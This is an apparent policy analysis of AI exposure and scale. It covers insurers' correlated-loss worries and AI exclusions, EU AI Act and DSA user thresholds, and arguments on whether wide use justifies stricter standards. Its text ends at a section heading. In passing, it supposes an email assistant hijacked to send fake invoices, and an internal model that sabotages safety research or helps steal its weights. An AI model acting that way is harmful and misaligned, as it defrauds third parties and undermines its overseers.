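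Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of exposure to a single event. Contracts between AI developers and their customers make it worse, according to a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous twelve months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. Most of the cost of a faulty model would therefore fall on the firms using it, and their insurers could receive thousands of separate claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

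### Do AI systems fail together?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same model or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the classic analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021): a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the errors coincide.

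*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated. This overstates the correlation for language models, because they choose words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation by having agents forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. The errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and at this correlation even a million would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A simulated market of ten agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

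The figure of 0.68 may not be the right one to put into the formula for the insurer's 1,000 firms, because it could come mostly from the choice of test questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on how independent models are expected to behave, and on which models and questions are included. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, their errors would have a correlation of 0.64, only because both models would tend to fail on the hard questions.

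The agents also all answered the same questions, but a law firm and a hospital give a model very different work. For routine mistakes, the correlation between the firm's losses and the hospital's is probably much lower than 0.68. It could be close to 1 for a faulty update or an outage, which reaches every customer at once. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, all its customers lost access together. Many could switch to another model, so the losses may have been small, but nobody could have predicted the suspension from a failure rate.

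*Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that losses can spread even between firms with different AI providers. Those providers may rent computers from the same cloud company or train their models on much the same text. Some attacks may also work against many models. The adaptive attacker in *BrowseSafe++* usually beat most of the models it faced, but it tailored its attempts, so this doesn't show that one message would have beaten them all.

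For many tasks, several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* calls model multiplicity. Developers might therefore be able to make failures less correlated without making them more common.

None of these studies measured insured losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which similarly complains that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. An insurer needs to know how often models fail and whether the failures could be correlated across its customers.

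### Exclusions

Until recently, most business policies covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, which insurers replaced with exclusions and separate cyber policies. One worry is accumulation, where one error produces many claims. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective products, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

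In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The first removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability cover. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover. The definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

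Insurers that adopt these exclusions are declining to price AI exposure, because the exclusions apply regardless of how much AI a firm uses. A shop that used a chatbot to write one leaflet loses cover for that leaflet, just as a company with a million AI conversations a day loses cover for those conversations.

CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to a finding by The Information that CSIS cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could void cover. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

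A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but how widely they do so may not be clear until policies come up for renewal. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh is a broker that earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to offer it.

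A narrower exclusion would target only accumulation. Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb covers some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model failure affects many clients at once. In the example of the 1,000 firms, an insurer with this wording would still pay for separate failures but not for the $1 billion event. Chubb warns in its customer guide that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic". The exclusion protects Chubb but leaves customers uninsured for widespread failures, when they also can't expect much help from the developer.

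### Policies written for AI

A few insurers and specialist agencies sell cover made for AI. The details in the table come from CSIS.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than agreed | Both sides agree an accuracy or error rate for one deployment |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
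| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI companies such as ElevenLabs | Up to $50 million |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Munich Re's policy most resembles an ordinary safety evaluation, because it pays when a measured failure rate passes a threshold. But that rate is measured on one customer's deployment, not on a public set of test prompts. Munich Re has itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before it offers cover. AXA XL's condition excludes firms that only use a service like ChatGPT, and the insurers of such firms would have the most trouble inspecting the model.

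The largest developers need far more cover than this. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

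### What the insurers don't know

An insurer without claims data might exclude even a safe technology because it couldn't tell that the technology was safe, so the exclusions don't prove that AI is unusually dangerous. The Swiss Re Institute finds that loss data remain very limited, according to Reinsurance News. Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, and an average of such figures would be almost meaningless.

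Surveys don't fill the gap. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and concluded that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". CSIS also cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But their answers didn't commit them to buying it, and the industry has an obvious interest in the result.

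Sellers of AI insurance have a commercial reason to stress that ordinary policies and methods are inadequate. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla argues that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable for systemic AI risk, according to Asia Insurance Review. The argument is sound, since it would be normal for a fault that occurs once a century to cause no losses for twenty years. But neither company has published a measured correlation that an insurer could use instead of loss histories.

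An insurer can limit its worst loss without knowing how correlated failures are. The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re advises reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to set limits on accumulated AI losses. If the insurer in the example accepted no more than 100 firms that relied on any one model, a fault in that model could cost it at most $100 million. To apply such a limit, the insurer would have to ask all its customers which models they use, including models inside software bought from other companies. The Lloyd's survey found that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

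Governments have agreed to bear losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism above the amount that private insurers can pay. CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI in the United States but acknowledges that the trigger would be harder to define. A nuclear accident happens at one known plant, whereas a fault in a model could cause losses at thousands of firms in different industries, and someone would have to establish that all the losses had the same cause.

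## Usage thresholds in law

An insurer can charge a little more for each extra unit of exposure, but legislators more often set a usage threshold, a number of users, customers or visitors above which a legal duty applies. Thresholds are easier to enforce than a sliding scale, but they depend on an agreed way of counting and can impose very different duties on two companies of almost the same size.

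The European Union has the most developed rules of this kind. Its AI Act mentions reach but relies mainly on computing power. This year, however, ChatGPT became subject to the strictest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act because of how many people use it.

### How the EU's AI Act treats reach

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, states that systemic risk rises with a model's capabilities and reach.

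A model can enter this group in two ways. If its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the size of the model, its test results and the tools it has access to. Two of the seven concern reach:

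- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU

The compute presumption is much stronger than the one based on business users. The law treats a model that passes the compute threshold as having systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. A model that reaches 10,000 business users has met only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to weigh the others. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model because of its reach, and it may have had little reason to, since the most popular models have probably passed the compute threshold.

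The 10,000 figure is also a crude measure of exposure, because a bank whose staff use a model all day and a florist who registered and never came back each count as one business user.

Compute has a practical advantage over user numbers because a developer knows it before release. But compute doesn't show whether a model has a thousand users or a billion.

Lawyers could also disagree about whether reach alone is enough to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high capability, but the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a narrow reading, the European Commission could not designate a chatbot without such capabilities, however many people used it. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the broader view that some models below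 the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal for counting users

The Act doesn't explain how to measure reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study, which doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

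The study counts only people who interact with a model directly, by sending it something it responds to, toward the model's reach. People who read an AI-written article or see a social media feed sorted by AI don't count. Röttger and colleagues argue that including them would put every internet user within reach of the major models and make the number meaningless.

That keeps the count usable but leaves out many of the people a model can harm. If an attacker takes over an email assistant and uses it to send fake invoices, the victims may never have used the assistant.

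Companies that offer a model would report three numbers each month:

- registered users of an app or website who sent the model more than N requests
- for people without an account, internet addresses that sent more than N requests
- customers who made more than N requests through an API

The study does not set a value for N but suggests that it should be above 1, to exclude people who tried the model once, and low enough to include casual users. Above N, someone who sends ten messages a month counts the same as someone who sends ten thousand. The result therefore measures how many people use the model but not how much each person uses it, which could matter for harms that occur only with heavy use.

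The API figure can be far too low, because a single customer may have built an app with millions of users. Suppose a model has 5,000 API customers and one of them runs a tutoring app with 2 million users. The model's reach is then about 400 times the API count. To correct this, Röttger and colleagues would require the app's owner to report its users too. This would count some people twice, such as those who use the same model through two companies, but the researchers expect the overlap to make little difference.

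Two thresholds would limit the paperwork. A company would report only if its AI services had more users than a first threshold, probably in the thousands. The study expects this would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator would then add up the reported users for each model and treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only if the total passed a second threshold, probably in the millions.

This would work for open models that companies host for others. It would miss people who download a model and run it privately, although Röttger and colleagues doubt there are enough of them to affect the result.

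They reject downloads, citations and social media mentions, which are easier to collect but measure popularity rather than use. These counts don't show how many people in the EU used a model last month, or whether use has since fallen. The same objections apply to the weights that Foundjem and colleagues built from downloads and citations to compare attack counts.

The other method is to survey the public. People who use ChatGPT often don't know which model answers them. A regulator would also need a large sample in every member state and would need to repeat the survey regularly. Röttger and colleagues conclude that only the companies can supply accurate figures, but they don't address whether the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand them.

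### Is bias the main risk from reach?

Röttger and colleagues argue that reach mainly creates risks from bias, such as a model slanting political information, reinforcing stereotypes, favouring American cultural norms or spreading misconceptions about climate change. One person's conversations with such a model hardly matter to society, but millions of people's conversations might gradually change public opinion, even if the model isn't advanced. They consider these risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but "almost certainly" present already.

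This conclusion depends on the study's narrow definition, under which reach creates a risk only if the risk would be absent without wide use. Unsafe advice about self-harm doesn't qualify, because it can hurt the first person who receives it. But the total harm from such advice grows with the number of users, so a regulator concerned with total risk has good reason to count it.

Like bias, the simultaneous failures that worry insurers meet the study's definition, because they require many firms to rely on one model. Röttger and colleagues write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". That is reasonable for slow changes in opinion, but much less certain for a simultaneous failure in a widely used agent.

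The study also illustrates its claims about bias with examples but doesn't measure how much any model has changed people's beliefs. Its case for how to count users is stronger than its case for which harms the count should represent.

### User numbers in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code. The code's final safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets no usage threshold, but it lists the number of business users and end-users as a possible source of systemic risk. This number includes people who use the model through another company's product.

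The code gives reach a secondary role. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, including that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Growth with reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. The code therefore follows the narrower reading of the Act and would exclude harm that arises purely from wide use of an ordinary model.

The number of users has little formal effect on the decision to release a model. Developers that sign the code must sort systemic risks into tiers and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must define the tiers by capability and may add other measures, such as the number of users. If a developer doesn't include that number, a model stays in the same tier when its audience doubles.

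Reach matters more after release. Developers must give the Commission's AI Office a report that describes how people use the model and are expected to use it. They must update it if a material change in how the model is used or integrated into other systems undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't define a material change, so one developer might update its report after its number of users grows by 20% and another only after its number doubles.

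The code also covers some aspects of how a model is integrated into other systems. Its list of risk sources includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Developers must keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated, but only as far as they know, and they may know little about their API customers' systems.

### Which ChatGPT users counted

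The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry or link to other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. All of them have basic duties, but those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, have much stricter ones. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that services of this size can cause harms to society that differ in scope and impact from those caused by smaller services.

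The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service subject to the act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when it answers.

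The European Commission (2026) lists 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT, three and a half times the threshold. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only people who used ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only part of ChatGPT's audience in the EU. Someone who practised Spanish with ChatGPT every day without prompting a web search would not be counted.

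The figure also does not show how many people use any one model behind ChatGPT, and it excludes people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps.

A large audience matters only if a service fits one of the DSA's legal categories. WhatsApp came under the strictest rules in January because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, rather than its private messages, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). The chatbot Grok is part of the social network X, which the Commission had already designated. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said ChatGPT would have been treated differently if, like Grok, it had been built into a social network.

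The Commission's list of 6 November doesn't include Google's Gemini app as a separate service, despite its huge worldwide audience.

### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

OpenAI has four months from the Commission's notice to meet the extra duties. It must assess the systemic risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to minors, mental and physical health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. An independent auditor must check its compliance every year, and regulators can demand data.

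Breaching these duties can lead to large fines. In May, the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Data access is the duty most relevant to measuring exposure. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks in the EU. If they can get both the number of harmful conversations and the total number of conversations, they can calculate what share of conversations are harmful. Public incident databases don't include the total needed for this calculation.

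It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment. If OpenAI could limit the assessment to web searches, it might leave out the long private conversations in which emotional dependence is most likely to develop.

User numbers can now also affect who enforces the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. This changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office also supervises most systems whose developer built the underlying model. It matters more for a system such as a shopping assistant that a marketplace has built on another company's model, because supervision moves from national authorities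 to the AI Office once the marketplace is designated as a very large platform.

### How other laws measure scale

Legislators elsewhere have measured use differently, and some have not considered user numbers at all. The UK's Online Safety Act combines user numbers with a service's features. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the number of daily users to decide which foreign companies need a local representative, and the California AI Transparency Act uses monthly visitors or users. China's internet regulator included thresholds based on user numbers in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots.

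California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, use both training compute and revenue as thresholds. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on with legislators.

| Law and measure | Number | Duty triggered | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks | Smaller models with many users |
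| EU AI Act, business users | 10,000 in the EU | None directly, but counts towards designation | How much each business uses the model |
| EU Digital Services Act, monthly users | 45 million in the EU | Risk assessment, audits, access to data | Services outside its categories |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1, monthly users and features | More than 34 million in the UK with a recommender system, or 7 million if users can also share content | Extra duties on transparency and user control | Small services with dangerous content |
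| China's draft rules, registered or monthly users | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Security assessment | How long people spend with the service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, daily users | Average of 1 million in South Korea | Local representative, for foreign companies | Large audiences of occasional users |
| California AI Transparency Act, monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Detection tool and labels for AI-made images, video and audio | How much content each person makes |
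| SB 53 and RAISE Act, compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Free users and widely used smaller models |

None of these laws bases its threshold on the number of queries, which would be the most direct measure of how often a model can fail. South Korea's daily average of users comes closest, because it reflects how often people return. A service with a million monthly users would meet the South Korean test if they all opened it every day, but would average only about 33,000 users a day if each opened it once a month. A company can also qualify in South Korea through its revenue.

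The UK rules combine a service's reach with what it can do. A platform with a recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, normally needs more than 34 million users to enter Category 1. If users can also forward or share posts, the threshold drops to 7 million. In effect, easy sharing counts as much as having about five times as many users. A similar rule for AI could set a lower threshold for assistants that can send email and make payments than for those that can only answer questions.

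Campaigners criticised the UK thresholds because they leave out small forums that encourage suicide. Parliament had amended the law so that the government could place a service in Category 1 based on its features alone, but the government kept a minimum number of users. Small services still have to deal with illegal content, so their users miss only the additional Category 1 protections. The case illustrates the difference between aggregate and individual risk, since a forum with a few thousand users may cause little of the country's total harm but be extremely dangerous to the people who visit it.

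China's draft sets by far the lowest threshold for monthly users, at 1/450 of the DSA's, although China has about three times the EU's population. One reason may be that the draft covers a narrower hazard. Companion chatbots can encourage emotional dependence, so a regulator might want to examine them before they become popular. The draft would also require an assessment when a human-like service launches or changes substantially, however many users it has.

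Revenue is a poor measure of exposure. A developer that serves 200 million people free of charge and earns $400 million a year would avoid the heavier duties in California, while one that earns $600 million from a few large customers would be subject to them. A revenue test is better justified as a measure of which companies can afford to comply. Compute similarly serves as a measure of capability. The two American laws mainly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the number of ordinary users is a poor guide to those risks.

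### Chemicals: more evidence at each step

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation comes closer to weighting evidence by exposure. Companies must supply more safety data on a substance as the tonnage they make or import each year rises.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of evidence added at this step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Skin and eye irritation, gene mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas |
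| 10 | Toxicity over 28 days, screening for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety report |
| 100 | Toxicity over 90 days, effects on unborn young in one species |
| 1,000 | Effects on unborn young in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction |

Unlike the ICH guideline for drug trials, this regulation explicitly requires more evidence as the market grows. Each step is a tenfold increase, so a company that grows gradually takes on the cost in stages.

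The higher tonnage tiers require different kinds of study rather than more repetitions of tests such as the irritation test. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer whose model's audience grew tenfold to replay real conversations or commission an outside attack test, since a longer list of similar prompts would add little.

Tonnage is an imperfect measure of exposure. A thousand tonnes of a substance that stays inside sealed factory equipment may reach fewer people than one tonne in a cosmetic. The regulation therefore requires less data for some substances that companies use only under strict controls. It also has separate rules for the most dangerous substances, which may need authorisation even in small amounts.

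Counting each company separately leaves another gap. Ten importers that each bring in 0.9 tonnes supply 9 tonnes between them, but none has to register. Röttger and colleagues avoid most of this problem by adding up a model's users across all the companies that offer it.

### Companies that count their own users

A company that would face costly duties above a threshold has a reason to report a low number. In 2024, the messaging service Telegram claimed to have 41 million users in the EU, just under the DSA threshold. The Joint Research Centre began a technical investigation to find the true number, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*. A number just under the threshold is a reason to check but does not prove deception. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2025) confirmed that Telegram had still not been designated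 in February 2025.

Companies can report low user counts largely because they decide which parts of a service to include. Discord (2026) reports that the parts of its chat service that may qualify as an online platform have "well below 45 million" EU users, without giving a number. In 2023, the digital rights group Access Now estimated in *VLOPs or flops* that Discord had around 33 million users in France and Germany alone. Both could be right if many of those people used only private messages.

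The definition of a user can matter just as much. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the DSA also excludes some incidental use, such as seeing a platform's content only through a link on another service.

The online fashion shop Zalando went to court over how many of its users counted under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). More than 83 million people used its site each month, but the DSA applied only to the part where other companies sold their products. Zalando estimated that this part had about 30 million users, based on that part's share of sales. Zalando lost because it couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's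 appeal*, 2025).

That ruling gives companies a good reason to keep proper records. OpenAI can report search users separately because it knows when ChatGPT searches the web. A company that couldn't separate search from chat might have to count all its users.

The Commission can also demand an explanation of a company's figures or designate a service on the basis of other information. Its list gives Pornhub's audience as "above 45" million, a figure the Commission determined itself. The DSA would also let it adopt a standard counting method.

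For AI models, a regulator would also need to check how a company had divided its users between models. A developer that ran three slightly different versions of a model, each with 20 million users, could keep all of them under a threshold of 45 million. Röttger and colleagues propose counting each model separately but don't discuss this kind of splitting. One remedy would be to add together the users of versions that behave in much the same way.

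### Just above and just below the threshold

Like CISA's patching directive, the DSA treats exposure as a yes-or-no question. Roblox, a gaming platform, reported 46.6 million EU users when the Commission designated it. With 44.6 million, about 4% fewer, it would have had none of the extra duties. ChatGPT has more than three times as many users as Roblox but is in the same legal tier.

A company near such a threshold might avoid growing, or make part of its service harder to reach. Its duties could also start and stop as its audience fluctuated. The DSA reduces these problems by using six-month averages, giving newly designated services four months to prepare, and ending a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year. The adult site Stripchat lost its designation in May 2025, and its extra duties ended four months later.

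Those measures prevent sudden changes but don't make duties rise with exposure. The DSA links the two only loosely, by requiring measures proportionate to the risks a company finds. Using several thresholds, as the chemicals regulation does, would make each increase in duties smaller, but companies would have more thresholds to dispute and regulators would have more to check.

### Nearly two years from threshold to duty

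ChatGPT's search features were new in late 2024, and their audience grew quickly. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the Commission, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Average for the period ending | Monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
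|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

Averages lag behind a growing audience because they include earlier months, when fewer people used the service. If use grew at a steady rate between the second and third periods, ChatGPT search had about 60 million users in March 2025, although the reported average was under 45 million. OpenAI published the next figure in October 2025. The Commission took another ten months to designate the service, and the new duties apply from January 2027, nearly two years after the audience probably passed the threshold.

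The longest delay came from classifying ChatGPT rather than counting its users. In April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, the Commission was still assessing whether the rules could apply, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). Shein, by contrast, clearly ran an online marketplace, and the Commission designated it two months after it reported 108 million users in February 2024. The Commission and OpenAI had nonetheless both treated ChatGPT as subject to the basic duties for search engines since 2024.

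The Commission concluded in its 2025 report that the threshold and the legal categories worked well, but acknowledged that it might need to revisit them for generative AI in its next review, due by November 2027. A category specifically for AI assistants would remove most of the ten-month delay. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would shorten the wait for new figures.

A similar delay would make a threshold for individual models ineffective, because developers replace models so quickly that one could be obsolete before the duties for it began. The DSA avoids this problem by designating the service, so the duties for ChatGPT will continue when OpenAI changes the model behind it.

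A regulator that wants to assess the model itself could use the service's current audience to forecast the model's reach. If a developer plans to make a new model the default for 100 million people, the regulator can predict its reach fairly well before release, and the developer could supply the extra evidence by then. A new service has no audience yet, so the regulator would still have to rely on capability or wait for the first user figures.

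## Does wider use justify a stricter standard?

Laws with usage thresholds put heavier duties on popular services. The argument for treating AI models the same way has two premises: harm grows with use, and regulators should limit total harm. If both are true, it seems to follow that widely used models should meet a stricter standard.

A stricter standard could mean more evidence, earlier testing or a lower permitted failure rate. Wider use is a good reason to require more evidence and earlier testing. It is a weaker reason to lower the permitted failure rate, because that argument leaves out the benefits of use.

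### Benefits grow with use too

For accidents, harm does grow with use. For deliberate misuse, it depends more on how many attackers have access.

It's harder to defend the premise that regulators should limit total harm, whatever the benefits. Suppose each query brings an average benefit b, and the model fails with probability p and does harm h when it fails. Over n queries,

**net benefit = n × (b − p × h)**

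More queries multiply a model's benefits and harms equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A model that does more good than harm with a thousand users also does so with a billion.

Suppose an answer from the hypothetical Model A, which fails on 1 prompt in 100,000, is worth one cent on average, and each failure does $100 of harm. The average harm per answer is then a tenth of a cent. At a billion prompts a day, the model provides $10 million of benefits and does $1 million of harm. A regulator that capped harm at $100,000 a day would block it, and people without an equally good alternative would lose far more than they gained. The cap would also be easy to get around. If 1,000 small models with the same failure rate split those prompts equally, each would stay under the cap with $1,000 of harm a day, but the total harm would still be $1 million.

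Benefits and harms are only roughly proportional to use. The people with the most to gain may adopt a model first, so later users may benefit less. Some uses also reduce harm directly. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, but they assumed that defenders would gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from the two least skilled tiers of attacker, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

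### Why scale calls for more evidence

A test costs about the same however many people use the model, but its result is worth more when the model has more users. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would cost each user $1 a year. The test would prevent an expected $100 of harm a year if the model had 1,000 users, and $10 million if it had 100 million.

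Wide use also makes early testing more important. If the developer found the same fault a month after release, the delay would cost about $80 with 1,000 users and $8 million with 100 million users.

Fixing a model has similar economies of scale. Suppose a new classifier costs $1 million a year and halves Model A's failures. It would prevent $500,000 of harm a day and cover its annual cost in two days. The same classifier would prevent only about $1,800 of harm a year on an identical model that receives 10,000 prompts a day.

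Regulators in some industries require companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as one of several criteria for acceptable risk. Under that rule, a regulator could require the classifier for Model A but not for its small twin, which would give Model A the lower failure rate. Unlike a cap on total harm, this rule requires only improvements that are worth their cost, so a popular model with no such improvements left could stay in use.

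### When scale calls for a lower failure rate

The proportionality argument fails if harm grows faster than use. This can happen when many firms suffer the same failure at once (the correlated loss that worries insurers), or when a slight political bias matters only because millions of people encounter it. Suppose benefits grow in proportion to use but harm grows with its square, and a model's benefits are ten times its harm at 100 million prompts a day. At a billion prompts a day, harm would equal benefits, and the developer would have to cut the failure rate to a tenth of its original level to restore the ratio.

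It also fails if the benefits go to some people and the harm to others. For example, attackers might sometimes trick an email assistant into sending fake invoices. As more people adopt the assistant, someone who doesn't use it receives more fake invoices. Unlike the users, that person gets none of the benefit and didn't choose to take a risk. If the number of users grows tenfold, the developer has to make the assistant fail a tenth as often to keep that person's risk the same.

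### Four deployments, three rankings

The table compares four hypothetical deployments. A harm unit is the harm done by a typical failure of the mass chatbot.

| Deployment | Queries a day | Failure rate | Failures a day | Harm units per failure | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass chatbot | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Companion app for teenagers | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
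| Coding agent with live credentials | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Internal research model | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |

Each measure gives a different order, from worst to best:

| Rank | By failure rate | By number of failures | By expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companion app | Mass chatbot | Internal model |
| 2 | Coding agent | Companion app | Coding agent |
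| 3 | Mass chatbot | Coding agent | Mass chatbot |
| 4 | Internal model | Internal model | Companion app |

The internal model has the lowest failure rate and the fewest failures, but by far the highest expected harm. It fails once every 100 days on average, perhaps by sabotaging safety research or helping someone steal its weights. Its ranking depends on the guess that such a failure does 100 million units of harm. The coding agent would rank first if the true figure were less than a fiftieth of that, and the internal model would rank last if it were less than a two-hundredth.

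The model's failure rate would also be a guess. By the rule of three, the company would need 3 million queries without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in a million, and it would take 300 days to collect that many in ordinary use.

The companion app ranks last in total expected harm, but it is much more dangerous to its users than the mass chatbot. A teenager who sends it 20 messages a day can expect about seven failures a year, or 37 units of harm. Someone who sends the mass chatbot as many messages can expect 0.07 units, about one five-hundredth as much.

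### How aviation limits risk to the fleet and to each passenger

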